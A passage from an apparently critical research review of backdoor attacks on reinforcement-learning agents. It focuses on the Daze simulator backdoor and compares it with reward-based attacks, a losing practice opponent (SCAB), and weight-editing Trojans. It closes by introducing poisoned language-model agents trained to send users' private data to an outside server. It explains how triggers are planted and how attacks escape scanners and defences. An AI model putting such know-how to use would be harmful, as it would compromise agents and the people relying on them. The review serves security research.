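In general, repeating the state lowers the agent's expected return by (1 − γ) × V(s), minus any reward for that step. That loss is roughly the average reward for one step, so an attacker can outweigh it with a longer daze. Rathbun and colleagues set the number of random steps by multiplying the agent's error by a constant, k, and rounding up, with k = 8 in their main experiments. If the agent picks from a short list of actions, any wrong choice counts as an error of 1 and leads to eight random steps. In the corridor, that would lower the value of ignoring the lamp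 to about 7.15, well below 9.

For continuous actions between −1 and 1, the error is the largest distance between any component of the action and its target. The maximum error of 2 gives 16 random steps, while a nearly correct action gives only one or two. The algorithm can therefore improve the agent's response gradually instead of having to find the exact target by chance. The illustration also fits results from a simulated hopping robot, where success rates were 25 to 40 per cent with k = 1 and 86 to 94 per cent with k = 8. A longer daze may also have helped because a heavier punishment is easier to learn from.

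A longer daze does not help if the agent's actions don't matter while it lasts. For example, a robot waiting for a lift loses nothing by acting randomly, as long as it stays by the door. If the daze ends before the lift arrives, the robot has no reason to obey a trigger that appears while it waits.

### Earlier theory of poisoned environments

Studies of transition attacks before Daze had less encouraging results for an attacker. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, considered an attacker who wants the agent to follow a target policy that prescribes an action in every state. The attacker can change either the rewards or the transitions, and the target policy must beat every other policy by a margin ε in average reward per step.

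They proved that an attacker can always achieve this by changing the rewards, but changing only the transitions sometimes fails. For example, if all rewards are equal or nearly equal, where an action leads makes little difference, so no policy can beat the others by the required margin. In a test world with four states, attacks on transitions became impossible once ε exceeded 0.85, while attacks on rewards remained possible but required larger changes as ε grew.

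When rewards do vary enough, the attacker can use what Rakhsha and colleagues call a sink state, the state with the lowest value under the target policy. The attacker leaves the transitions for target actions unchanged and makes other actions more likely to lead to the sink. The method works if taking a non-target action loses the agent more future reward than it gains immediately, by at least the required margin. The attacker must know the task's rewards and transitions to find the sink and check this condition, and the theory assumes this knowledge.

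A dazed state is in effect an artificial sink. The simulator creates a state that is bad in almost any task, so the attacker does not have to search the task for a bad place to send the agent.

The added trigger states are a more fundamental change, because the attacker no longer has to overturn the agent's preferences in the task's own states, where the user's rewards favor other actions. The earlier theory required this. Daze leaves those states alone and adds new ones, where the user's task doesn't specify what to do. The attacker can choose what each action does there, so that "stay" lets the agent carry on as usual and "forward" makes it lose control. The target action never has to be good for the task, because the simulator does not execute it during training.

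The difference also comes partly from how the two theories assign rewards. Rakhsha and colleagues tie each reward to the state and the agent's chosen action, so changing a transition does not change the immediate reward. In the theory of Daze, when an action is swapped, the agent receives the reward for the replacement action. That is why Daze fails in the version of the corridor that rewards choosing "forward". It also fails if all rewards are equal, since random actions then do not reduce the return and Assumption 1 does not hold.

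The earlier theory includes a guarantee about learning. An agent's regret is the total reward it loses while learning, compared with the best policy. Rakhsha and colleagues show that if regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the share of steps on which the agent departs from the target policy shrinks towards zero. The guarantee weakens as the margin ε gets smaller. The theorems about Daze establish that obeying is better but set no minimum margin, so they do not yield a similar guarantee.

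Later work relaxed some of the demands on the attacker, but the attacker still needed rewards. In *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues extended their theory to discounted returns and to attackers who change rewards and transitions together, but still assumed that the attacker knows the original task. In *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020), Sun, Huo and Huang objected that real attackers rarely know so much. They designed an attacker that starts with no knowledge of the task and learns by observing the agent's states, actions and rewards. They also considered it often unrealistic to assume that an attacker can alter an environment's transitions, but anyone who writes a simulator can do this.

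### Swapping actions while watching the rewards

*Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) describes Daze's closest forerunner, an attack that also swaps actions. The attacker sits between the agent and its environment. It lets the agent's action through if it is the one the attacker prefers, and can otherwise replace it with the worst action, so that the preferred action comes to look best.

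The attacker never alters a reward, but Liu and Lai state that the attacker monitors the reward signals, so this attack is not reward-free. An attacker who starts with no knowledge of the task needs these signals because they are the only evidence of which action is worst.

The attack also cannot teach the worst available policy, because the attacker would have nothing worse to substitute. In the corridor, that policy is "stay in every cell". Daze can teach "stay" at the lamp because an agent that chooses it there actually moves forward.

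Liu and Lai also described an exchange attack, in which the attacker executes the best action when the agent chooses the target action, and vice versa. They set it aside because the attacker would have to intervene on most steps once the agent had learned the target policy, and because the agent would keep earning as much as before. Neither is a drawback for a backdoor. The trigger appears on few steps, so the attacker seldom has to intervene, and the attacker wants the agent to keep earning its normal return.

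Daze rewards obedience in much the same way as this exchange, but it doesn't require knowing the best action. The null transition lets the agent take its usual action instead of the best one, and a random action replaces the worst one.

Rathbun and colleagues describe Daze as the first reward-free backdoor attack on this kind of agent. *Fox in the Henhouse* (ICML 2026) describes another attack that needs no access to rewards, but its attacker supplies a policy that the victim uses in training instead of supplying the simulator.

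### Why not simply read the rewards?

One objection to the threat model is that a malicious simulator could often read the rewards anyway. A simulator installed as a library usually runs in the same process as the training program, and code can generally read the memory of its own process. The simulator could also install malware that reads the rewards. An attacker with that much access might not bother to tamper with training. Vyas and colleagues, for instance, planted a backdoor after training, without access to any training, validation or test data.

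The objection is correct for a simulator that runs unprotected on the user's machine, because only convention keeps it away from the rewards and an attacker can ignore that. The restriction is more realistic when the user runs the simulator on a remote server or in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that keeps a program away from the rest of the computer. The simulator then receives only what the user sends it, so it cannot reach rewards that the user computes elsewhere. This separation would stop the earlier reward-based attacks but not Daze. Rathbun and colleagues give no figures on how many users work this way, so it is hard to say how often the difference matters.

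Leaving the rewards unchanged also makes the attack harder to detect. Malware scanners look for behavior such as tampering with other programs' memory, changing system files or contacting unknown servers. Daze does none of this, and a scanner cannot tell that a movement is wrong for the action that preceded it. This advantage is smaller if someone reads the source code, so Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators, though they add that code analysis can fail.

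Reading the rewards would also be harder than the objection suggests. Users write their own training programs, which store rewards in different places and formats, so malware that works on one machine may fail to find them on another. Daze uses only the exchange of actions and states, which every user's program must have. Malware would probably still be simpler for attacking one known victim whose machine is unprotected. Daze suits an attacker who wants to release one simulator to many unknown users, some of whom take precautions.

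### Reward-based and reward-free backdoors compared

Rathbun and colleagues consider altered rewards much easier to detect than Daze's altered transitions, because a reward is a single number and usually deterministic, while Daze's changes can pass for domain randomisation.

| | Reward-based backdoors | Reward-free backdoor (Daze) |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Observations and rewards; in some attacks, also the agent's actions or the record of them | Observations, and which action the simulator executes after a trigger |
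| Access needed | The rewards; for SleeperNets and Q-Incept, also the stored training records | The simulator's transitions and the states it returns |
| Why the agent obeys the trigger | False rewards or false records make the target action look better | Ignoring the trigger leads to random actions, which earn lower genuine rewards |
| Trace left in training data | Rewards that do not match the user's formula; in Q-Incept, also actions that the agent did not take | Movements that do not match the agent's actions, repeated states, and marked observations; the rewards match the returned states |

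## Experiments with the reward-free attack, in simulation and on robots

According to the theorems, an agent trained under Daze gets the most reward by obeying the trigger, but sometimes by a margin so small that a learning algorithm could miss it. Rathbun and colleagues therefore tested the attack on nine tasks: three simulated bodies, four Atari games and two robot tasks of their own design. When the trigger was present, agents trained with PPO took the target action more than 92 per cent of the time on every task. The evidence is weaker on whether the attack leaves ordinary performance unchanged, and weakest on physical robots.

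### Design of the tests

For each task, they trained five agents with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, and averaged the results over 100 episodes. They used learning algorithms from CleanRL, a public library, with its default settings. They changed only the task and the length of training, and for the robot tasks they also ran 16 copies of the simulator in parallel. This makes the results more convincing, because nobody tuned the victim's training to suit the attack.

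The target action for the three simulated bodies was −1 on every joint, which makes them fall over or stop moving. The trigger appeared on 1 per cent of training steps for the simulated bodies and robots, and on 0.3 per cent for games.

Some of the triggers are more realistic than others. The Atari agents saw a checkerboard of 6×6 pixels in the top left corner of the screen, and the robots saw a plus-shaped object in front of the camera. For the simulated bodies, Rathbun and colleagues added an artificial flag to the agent's observation to mark triggered and dazed states. They wanted to compare attacks rather than triggers, and the flag guarantees that triggered states never occur naturally, as the theorems require. But a real robot would not normally have an input reserved for the attacker. The results for the simulated bodies therefore show that an agent learns the backdoor when the trigger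 is unmistakable, but not whether it would do so with a less obvious trigger.

The table gives the results for PPO. Half Cheetah is the two-legged runner described earlier, Hopper is a one-legged hopping robot, and Reacher is a jointed arm that has to touch a target. Reacher's returns are negative because its rewards are penalties. The figures after "±" are standard deviations.

| Task | Target action | Attack success rate | Benign return with Daze | Return without an attack | Daze rate |
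|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | −1 on every joint | 92.4% | 1,628 ± 100 | 1,736 ± 95 | 2.0% |
| Hopper | −1 on every joint | 94.1% | 2,322 ± 345 | 2,085 ± 287 | 0.3% |
| Reacher | −1 on every joint | 98.5% | −5.1 ± 0.7 | −5.4 ± 1.5 | 0.19% |
| Intersection | Full speed on both wheels | 92.3% | 226.7 ± 14.2 | 238.4 ± 2.1 | 2.3% |
| Waiter | Full speed while turning left | 93.2% | 392.7 ± 89.1 | 441.3 ± 19.1 | 1.7% |
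| Q*bert | Move right | 99.3% | 18,052 ± 883 | 17,322 ± 1,773 | 0.12% |
| Frogger | Move down | 99.9% | 479.8 ± 88.1 | 380.4 ± 89.1 | 0.23% |
| Pacman | Do nothing | 99.4% | 591.8 ± 169.3 | 628.7 ± 236.5 | 0.18% |
| Breakout | Do nothing | 97.6% | 465.6 ± 31.1 | 476.5 ± 9.4 | 0.19% |

### How much of the success is due to the backdoor

Rathbun and colleagues do not report how often an untouched agent takes the target action, so the success rates have no direct baseline. This hardly matters for Half Cheetah, where an action counts as a success only if all six torques are within 0.2 of −1. An action drawn at random meets that condition about once in a million tries. Trained agents do not act at random, but the failed attacks provide a rough control. After failed SleeperNets attacks, agents took the target action 3.3 per cent of the time on Half Cheetah, 7.5 per cent on Hopper and never on Reacher.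 After failed TrojDRL attacks on Waiter, they took it 5.4 per cent of the time.

The result for Intersection is harder to judge because the target action is full speed ahead, and a normal agent also drives ahead once the other robot has passed. Some of the 92.3 per cent may therefore be ordinary driving. Breakout has the same problem, since doing nothing is often harmless while the ball is far away, but that alone could hardly produce a rate of 97.6 per cent.

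The success rate also measures how often the agent takes the target action, not how often an accident follows. Taking the target action on nine steps out of ten is probably enough to make a runner fall, but a moment of full speed at a crossing may be harmless or fatal depending on its timing. Rathbun and colleagues do not report collision rates.

The daze rate shows how quickly the agents learned. In a game, each time the agent ignores the trigger, it loses control for eight steps. On Q*bert, the trigger appeared on 0.3 per cent of steps and the agent was dazed on 0.12 per cent, or 0.4 dazed steps per trigger. The agent therefore ignored about one trigger in twenty over the whole of training, including the early stages when it knew nothing. On Frogger, it ignored about one in ten.

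Continuous actions took longer to learn because the agent has to find the right combination of numbers rather than pick from a short list. On Intersection, where the trigger's size and position also varied, Daze disturbed 3.3 per cent of all steps, or about 66,000 in two million, counting both triggered and dazed ones. An inspector could therefore find more disturbed steps in the training data than the 1 per cent poisoning rate suggests. Rathbun and colleagues did not try to minimise the daze rate and expect that an attacker could lower it.

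### Ordinary performance

They report no drop in benign return on the three simulated bodies. The averages support this for Hopper and Reacher, but the backdoored Half Cheetah agents earned about 6 per cent less than clean ones. If the standard deviations describe the spread between the five agents, a gap that large would arise by chance more than one time in ten, so five agents are too few to show whether the attack lowers return on Half Cheetah.

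The results that favour Daze also call for caution, because most of the differences are smaller than the spread between agents. The Frogger agents trained under Daze earned 26 per cent more than clean agents, and Rathbun and colleagues suggest that the random actions may have acted like domain randomisation and made the agents more robust. They also write that Daze greatly outperforms the earlier attacks in benign return on the games, but on Breakout both TrojDRL and SleeperNets had higher averages than Daze.

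The losses are more consistent on the robot tasks, at 5 per cent on Intersection and 11 per cent on Waiter. The spread between agents also grows, from 2.1 to 14.2 on Intersection and from 19.1 to 89.1 on Waiter.

The reward formula for Intersection shows why a small loss can matter. The agent earns 20 points for each unit of distance it gains and 200 for reaching the far side, and it loses 100 for a collision. It also loses 5 points for every step within 0.6 metres of the other robot, and another 5 for every step in the junction before that robot has crossed. The agents trained under Daze earned 11.7 points less on average than clean ones. Two or three extra steps too close to the other robot on every run would explain the gap, and so would a crash on about one run in 26. A user would accept the extra steps but not the crashes, and the average return doesn't show which occurred. On Waiter,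 one poor agent among the five could account for most of the loss.

### Comparison with reward-based attacks

Rathbun and colleagues ran the earlier, reward-based attacks on the same tasks. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

| Task | Daze | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Q-Incept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4 | 20.3 | 3.3 | not tested |
| Hopper | 94.1 | 25.6 | 7.5 | not tested |
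| Reacher | 98.5 | 65.5 | 0.0 | not tested |
| Intersection | 92.3 | 65.5 | 99.8 | not tested |
| Waiter | 93.2 | 5.4 | 74.5 | not tested |
| Q*bert | 99.3 | 88.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Frogger | 99.9 | 95.7 | 100 | 99.2 |
| Pacman | 99.4 | 98.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 98.5 | 100 | 100 |

On every Atari game, Daze comes within 2.4 percentage points of the best reward-based attack. The Atari games are the fairer half of the comparison because the earlier attacks were designed for agents that choose from a list of actions. Two of those attacks also came from the same group as Daze, which presumably knew how to make them perform well.

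On the continuous tasks, Daze's lead is large but means less, because TrojDRL and SleeperNets had no version for continuous actions and Rathbun and colleagues had to make one. They replaced the fixed bonus for the target action with a term proportional to the distance between the chosen action and the target. The printed formula would reward the agent more for missing by a wider margin, so it is presumably missing a minus sign. The program seems to have had the sign right, since SleeperNets could hardly have reached 99.8 per cent on Intersection otherwise. Rathbun and colleagues left out Q-Incept because it has to find the action with the highest learned value, which is much harder over a continuous range than in a short list.

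They acknowledge that reward-based attacks may need better extensions for continuous tasks, which is the most natural reading of the results. Access to the rewards cannot itself be a handicap, because an attacker who can change them can also leave them alone and use Daze. The reward-based attacks that failed on Half Cheetah were one particular adaptation of two older methods.

The older attacks also did more damage to ordinary performance in some of these tests. TrojDRL's agents kept 35 per cent of the clean return on Half Cheetah and 47 per cent on Hopper. On Intersection, the average return under SleeperNets fell to 158.6, with a standard deviation of 137.7. This wide spread suggests that one or two of the five agents crashed routinely while the others drove normally.

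Daze had one advantage in the comparison, because its dazed steps were added on top of the triggered ones, while the other attacks were limited to the poisoning rate. Rathbun and colleagues found that giving the other attacks more triggers did not improve them and often lowered the benign return. They used the settings that worked best for each attack but do not report the results of that search.

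### Other learning algorithms

Because the attacker cannot know which learning algorithm a user will choose, Rathbun and colleagues repeated some of the tests with TD3 and DQN.

With TD3, the success rates rose to 99.5 per cent on Half Cheetah, 99.9 per cent on Hopper and 100 per cent on Reacher. These agents were also far better at the task than the PPO agents. On Half Cheetah, a clean TD3 agent earned 14,352, about eight times as much as a clean PPO agent, and the agents trained under Daze earned 14,660. This result matters for the theory because the theory concerns agents that do the task as well as possible, and the TD3 agents came much closer to that than the PPO agents did. The backdoor did not visibly reduce their performance.

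The corresponding figures for Hopper are unusable because the return given for clean TD3 agents, 2,085.4 with a standard deviation of 287.0, is almost certainly a copying error. It is identical to the one for PPO. If it were correct, the attack would have improved the agent's performance by 58 per cent.

DQN was less susceptible. On Q*bert the success rate was 96.5 per cent, but on Breakout it was 74.1 per cent and varied by 17.1 points between agents. Raising the poisoning rate from 0.3 to 1 per cent increased the Breakout success rate to 90.1 per cent. The benign returns stayed within the normal spread. On Breakout they were 333.7 at the lower poisoning rate and 320.8 at the higher one, compared with 348.8 for clean agents.

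Rathbun and colleagues call the DQN results preliminary, yet conclude that the attack stays effective when the attacker does not know the algorithm. That holds for most of the combinations they tried, but a developer has to set the poisoning rate before release, and on Breakout the same rate gave 97.6 per cent with PPO and 74.1 per cent with DQN.

The result also counts against their suggestion that TD3 learned the backdoor so well because of how it estimates values. DQN estimates values in a similar way but did worse than PPO on both games. The algorithms also differ in several other ways, so the explanation may still be partly right.

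### Longer and shorter dazes

The last simulations varied the poisoning rate and the constant k, which sets the length of the daze (at most 2k random steps). The table shows the attack success rates, in per cent, for PPO agents on Hopper.

| | Poisoning rate 0.25% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 29.7 | 26.5 | 40.3 | 25.2 |
| k = 4 | 79.7 | 89.3 | 69.9 | 55.0 |
| k = 8 | 86.9 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 85.8 |
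| k = 16 | 95.2 | 98.1 | 95.6 | 85.8 |

A longer daze helped the attack at every poisoning rate, as the theory predicts, but more frequent triggers helped only up to a point. The best result came with k = 16 and a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent, half the rate used in the main experiments. Even at 0.25 per cent, or about 5,000 triggers in two million steps, the attack succeeded 95.2 per cent of the time with the longest daze. An inspector therefore cannot assume that an effective attack will insert triggers frequently.

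The benign return stayed between 1,840 and 2,706 in 15 of the 16 settings, compared with 2,085 for clean agents. In the most aggressive setting, a poisoning rate of 2 per cent with k = 16, it fell to 1,408. This happened because each trigger could cause up to 32 random steps, so an agent that ignored every trigger would spend nearly two-fifths of its training on random steps.

Five of the other 15 averages lie more than one standard deviation above the clean return, although Rathbun and colleagues write that all 15 lie within one. Because the five are higher, they give no sign of harm, but they do show how noisy the measure is. The return for the setting used in the main experiments also varies, from 2,322 in one set of results to 1,926 in the other.

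The published figures contain other errors. For Frogger, the standard deviation of Daze's success rate is 3.1 points around an average of 99.9 per cent, which is impossible for five agents whose rates cannot exceed 100. TrojDRL has the same 3.1 in the same column, so somebody probably copied it. SleeperNets also has an impossible deviation on Waiter, 49.4 points around an average of 74.5 per cent. These errors cast little doubt on the main finding, because the high success rates recur across nine tasks and three algorithms, but comparisons that depend on a few points of return deserve little weight.

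All of these measurements come from the group that invented the attack, and no independent replication appears to have been published. A replication should be feasible, because Rathbun and colleagues released their code and settings, and the tests on simulated bodies and games use standard tasks and a public library. It would be most useful if it did three things the original did not: measure how often clean agents take the target action, use more than five agents per task, and test the simulated bodies with a trigger that a real sensor could detect.

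### The two robot tasks

Rathbun and colleagues tested sim-to-real transfer only on two tasks, Intersection and Waiter, which they built in PyBullet and then reproduced in a laboratory.

Intersection uses two Turtlebot2s, small wheeled robots common in research. The trained robot starts on the south side of a crossing and has to reach the other side. The second robot follows a fixed program. It approaches from the east, stops just before the junction for a random time, and then goes straight or turns right with equal probability. The trained robot cannot know in advance how long to wait, so it has to watch the second robot. Its actions are the target speeds of its two wheels. An episode ends after a collision, a successful crossing or 1,000 steps.

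In Waiter, a Fetch robot, which is larger and has an arm, carries a red ball on a plate to a table three metres away. Nothing holds the ball in place, so the robot has to move gently. It controls its forward speed and its rate of turning. It receives 200 points for each unit of distance gained and 100 for arriving, and the episode ends if the ball falls off. The target action combines full speed with a sharp left turn, one of the worst actions for keeping the ball on the plate.

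Both reward formulas depend on the robots' positions, not on the action the agent chose. This suits Daze, which fails if the user rewards the agent for choosing an action that the simulator then replaces.

Each robot sees only through a depth camera, which records the distance to each point in view instead of its colour. The policy receives the last eight images, reduced to 84×84 pixels. In the simulator, the trigger is a small plus-shaped object in front of the robot. Its position, size and depth values vary slightly during training so that the agent learns to respond to more than one exact pattern. For the trigger in the laboratory, Rathbun and colleagues cut a plus sign out of foam and hung it from the ceiling.

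They also made the laboratory as similar to the simulator as they could. The two had nearly the same dimensions, and flat walls around the robots kept background objects out of view. The real images were noisier than the simulated ones, but they found this had little effect on the policy. These precautions are sensible for a first demonstration, but they remove many of the difficulties a backdoor would face in a street or a restaurant, where the trigger would have to stand out among objects that the simulator never contained.

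### What happened on the hardware

Rathbun and colleagues measured the success rates of 92.3 per cent for Intersection and 93.2 per cent for Waiter in simulation. For the physical robots, they provide videos and speed plots but no success rate.

In the Intersection videos without the foam sign, the robot crosses safely whether the other robot goes straight or turns. If the other robot turns, the first one waits several seconds before moving. With the sign present, it begins to stop, then continues forward and drives into the other robot. This is more informative than a crash alone because the robot had started to behave correctly before it saw the trigger. In Waiter, the Fetch robot normally moves slowly to the table with the ball still on the plate. With the sign present, it immediately spins left, hits a wall and drops the ball.

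The plots cover two runs for each task, one with the trigger and one without. On Intersection, the robot accelerated forward and almost never turned when the trigger was in view. On Waiter, the robot drove forward in both runs, which is half of the target action, so only the turning changed. It turned almost always to the left with the trigger, and in both directions without it as it balanced the ball.

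This evidence shows that a backdoor planted in a simulator can work on a physical robot, but it is almost no guide to how often one would. A single success in a single attempt is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 5 per cent, and a video does not show how many attempts came before it.

The demonstration also lacks a control. A piece of foam hanging in front of a depth camera is unusual enough that it might disturb even a robot that nobody has tampered with. Rathbun and colleagues report no physical run in which a clean policy was shown the sign, or in which the corrupted policy was shown foam of another shape. Disturbance alone is an unlikely explanation, because each robot took the action its own attacker had chosen, and the two target actions were different. Still, a dozen runs with a clean policy would have settled the question with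 little effort.

### A measured success rate on another robot

Physical success rates are available for a different attack, DGBA (diffusion-guided backdoor attack). It targets a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that steers by a colour camera and LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. The trigger is a printed patch on the floor. On a real robot, the corrupted policies had an attack success rate of 83.5 per cent and scored 89.1 per cent on ordinary navigation.

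The attacker in these tests controls the training program, which gives it far more power than the developer of a simulator has. After each normal round of PPO training, the attacker uses the rewards to pick the 5 per cent of steps on which the agent's action turned out much better or much worse than expected. The attacker then pastes the patch into the camera images for those steps and trains the network directly to output the chosen speeds. A diffusion model generates many variants of the patch so that the policy does not depend on one exact image. DGBA leaves the rewards unchanged, but it is a reward-based backdoor by the definition used here because the attacker has to read them.

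The robot results bear on how well Daze's simulated success rates carry over to hardware. Success on the real robot fell from 83.5 to 43.4 per cent when the developers replaced the varied patches with a single fixed one, and to 56.7 per cent when they instead stopped varying the patch's brightness, contrast and size during training. They attribute much of the difficulty to the LiDAR readings, which change from run to run and are not affected by the patch.

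Daze's robots had no such second sensor, so the foam sign appeared in all of the policy's visual input. Rathbun and colleagues also varied their trigger during training, but only slightly. Differences in the trigger's appearance may affect a depth camera less than a colour camera, since a depth camera does not record printed colours or shading, but nobody has tested Daze on a robot that combines several sensors. For such a robot, the simulated rate of 92.3 per cent is best read as an upper estimate.

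More triggers helped DGBA on the physical robot but did not help Daze on Hopper. DGBA's attack success rose to 88.7 per cent at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent and 89.4 per cent at 15 per cent, while the score on ordinary navigation dropped to 81.6 per cent at the higher rate. Even DGBA's standard poisoning rate of 5 per cent is five times the rate Daze used for robots.

Rathbun and colleagues say they are the first to show a backdoor in a reinforcement-learning agent transferring to real robotic hardware. That claim is open to dispute, because the TurtleBot3 results came out in January 2026, a month before their paper. However, publication dates don't reliably show who ran an experiment first, since conference papers are usually finished months before they appear. It is safer to say that Daze is the first attack shown to work on a physical robot without access to the rewards or the training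 program.

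## Experiments on other untrusted parts of the training pipeline

Besides simulators, people who train agents download practice opponents, training libraries, finished policies and recorded demonstrations from strangers, and researchers have planted backdoors through each of these. Several of the attacks need no access to the agent's rewards, and one came out before Daze.

### A practice opponent that loses on purpose

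An agent learning a competitive game needs an opponent, and users often download a ready-made one. *Fox in the Henhouse* describes SCAB (supply-chain backdoor), in which such an opponent plants the backdoor using only legal moves, and the simulator is not tampered with. The trigger is the opponent doing nothing for four steps. The attacker wants the victim to respond by moving down four times in Pong, or by doing nothing for four steps in Boxing and in Surround, a game in which players must avoid running into walls.

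The opponent contains one policy that plays to win and another that loses as fast as possible. It normally plays to win, but occasionally it shows the trigger and checks the victim's response. If the victim performs the whole sequence of moves, the opponent switches to losing until it has given away a set amount of reward. To lose, it avoids the ball in Pong and moves its head into the victim's fist in Boxing. A small network infers the victim's moves from the opponent's observations with more than 99.5 per cent accuracy.

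Suppose that the victim loses one point on average by wasting four moves, and that the opponent then gives away three. Obeying the trigger brings the victim a net gain of two genuine points. SCAB therefore rewards obedience instead of punishing disobedience as Daze does. In a cooperative variant, which is closer to Daze, a teammate plays badly after the victim ignores the trigger. This variant succeeded 41.7 per cent of the time in a team version of Pong.

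The main tests used PPO and DQN with either a CNN, which received only the last ten frames, or an LSTM, which also retained information from earlier frames. The last two columns give the LSTM agents' returns, first without triggers and then against an opponent that uses triggers in 30 per cent of its steps.

| Game and algorithm | Success, CNN | Success, LSTM | Return, no triggers | Return, 30% triggers |
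|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, PPO | 34.4% | 48.0% | 14.1 | 3.7 |
| Pong, DQN | 31.4% | 39.0% | 14.0 | 5.5 |
| Boxing, PPO | 35.0% | 91.3% | 82.6 | 13.1 |
| Boxing, DQN | 33.8% | 86.5% | 80.5 | 27.4 |
| Surround, PPO | 67.3% | 83.2% | 9.0 | 0.7 |
| Surround, DQN | 53.4% | 84.4% | 9.3 | 1.3 |

The abstract of the ICML 2026 version reports a "peak attack success rate exceeding 90%" and an 80 per cent loss of return, with 3 per cent of the training data corrupted. Only one of the twelve combinations had a success rate above 90 per cent. Returns fell by 80 per cent or more in three of the twelve, and only at the highest trigger frequency. With triggers on 5 per cent of steps, the return in Boxing with PPO and an LSTM fell by 9 per cent.

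The 3 per cent figure is also doubtful. It is the probability that the opponent starts a trigger, and the published algorithm appears to apply this probability at every step of normal play. Each trigger lasts four steps, so triggers would fill about a tenth of all steps while the victim is still ignoring them, not counting the steps spent on deliberate losing.

The success rates understate how much the victims learned, because a success requires four correct actions in a row. An agent with an independent 75 per cent chance of getting each action right would succeed only 32 per cent of the time. In Surround, an attacked agent performed the four-step sequence 0.7 per cent of the time without the trigger, so chance explains almost none of its success with the trigger.

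The attack reduced ordinary performance in some tests. In Pong, PPO agents with a CNN scored 15.3 after the attack and 18.9 without it, a large drop for an attack that succeeded only 34 per cent of the time. In Simple Push, a game with continuous actions, the attack succeeded 78 per cent of the time, but the victim's return without triggers fell from −24.4 to −42.7, which a user would notice if they had a clean agent for comparison.

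One failed variation shows why success rates need a baseline. The researchers trained a network to choose the best moments to show the trigger. Its success rate rose above 80 per cent during training but was only 12 to 26 per cent in later tests in Pong. The network had learned to show the trigger when the victim was likely to perform the sequence anyway.

Further training against normal opponents weakened the backdoor without removing it. After 128,000 extra steps in Surround, the attack's success rate fell from 83.2 to 69.5 per cent. The way the attacker's opponent is delivered may offer better protection. This opponent has to keep count of its own reward and switch between policies, which an ordinary network's weights cannot do by themselves, so the user would have to run the attacker's code.

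### Was Daze the first reward-free backdoor?

SCAB is a reward-free backdoor by the definition used here, because its opponent neither reads nor changes the victim's rewards. It appeared as a preprint in May 2025, nine months before the paper on Daze. This contradicts Rathbun and colleagues' claim that all earlier backdoor attacks relied on altering or observing the agent's rewards.

SCAB does use information about rewards, though. The opponent adds up its own rewards, which in a zero-sum game also gives the victim's total. The attacker must also know the game and how it is scored to train the losing policy in advance. The developer of a Daze simulator doesn't need to know the victim's score or task.

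Daze is still the earliest known backdoor that works through a simulator's transitions without any information about rewards. It is also supported by a proof, while the evidence for SCAB is experimental.

### A training library and a finished policy

Vyas and colleagues attacked two other parts of the pipeline. Their first attack, TrojanentRL, modifies the rollout buffer, the component of a training library that stores the agent's recent experience until the learning algorithm uses it. The malicious buffer checks for a white patch in the corner of the image and alters the stored rewards to favour the target action. The attacker needs no access to the simulator or the user's own program, but the buffer must be able to read and change rewards, so this is a reward-based backdoor.

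Their other attack, InfrectroRL, takes place after training. The attacker takes someone else's trained policy, edits its weights and uploads the modified version under a similar name. This needs no training data or rewards, and it takes only minutes of computing.

The attacker picks one neuron in the first layer and disconnects it from every pixel outside a small area. Suppose the area has three pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the neuron multiplies them by 2, −1 and 3. The pattern (1, 0, 1) gives the highest sum, 5, so the attacker uses it as the trigger. The attacker then subtracts 4.9 from the sum, which leaves 0.1 for the exact pattern. If the first pixel is 0.9 instead of 1, the result is −0.1, and the neuron outputs zero. Later layers amplify any positive signal until it forces the target action.

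The table gives each attack's success rate and the share of a clean agent's return that the attacked agent kept when no trigger was present.

| Game | TrojanentRL, success | TrojanentRL, return kept | InfrectroRL, success | InfrectroRL, return kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 97.2% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Breakout | 29.9% | 97.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Q*bert | 31.3% | 89.5% | 100% | 85.2% |
| Space Invaders | 23.5% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
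| Seaquest | 96.7% | 75.8% | 100% | 87.3% |
| Beam Rider | 100% | 91.3% | 100% | 94.4% |

TrojanentRL did poorly in three of the six games. The cause may be the set-up rather than the component, because TrojDRL scored only 26.9 per cent on Breakout in the same tests, where choosing among the four actions at random would score 25 per cent. Kiourti and colleagues had reported 99 to 100 per cent for TrojDRL. InfrectroRL forces the target action almost every time. The accompanying proof that it does little harm to ordinary performance does not cover convolutional networks, the usual choice for Atari images.

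Vyas and colleagues argue, without an experimental result, that TrojanentRL survives full retraining because a user who retrains with the same buffer plants the backdoor again. Retraining from scratch with an uncompromised buffer should remove the backdoor, since no part of the attack would remain.

InfrectroRL's backdoor exists only in the weights, so training a new policy from scratch removes it. Repairing the old policy is harder. The researchers applied two published defences, SHINE and BIRD, and then showed the agents the trigger. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, agents attacked with TrojDRL recovered to 20.9 and 20.0, while those attacked with InfrectroRL stayed at −20.4 and −19.9. BIRD helped somewhat in Space Invaders, where at least one episode reached a normal score.

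### Language-model agents that copy a poisoned teacher

Language models increasingly act as agents that browse websites and call software tools. Developers often train them by imitation. A stronger model, the teacher, carries out tasks while a program records what it sees and does, and the developer fine-tunes a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the recorded actions. This training uses no reward, so it is not reinforcement learning, even though both involve an agent and an environment.

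*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways to poison this process: adding bad records to the training data, publishing a base model that already has a backdoor, and tampering with the environment that the teacher visits. In most tests, the attacker wanted the agent to send the user's private information to an outside server. The tasks came from two standard benchmarks, τ-Bench (customer service with software tools) and WebArena (web browsing).

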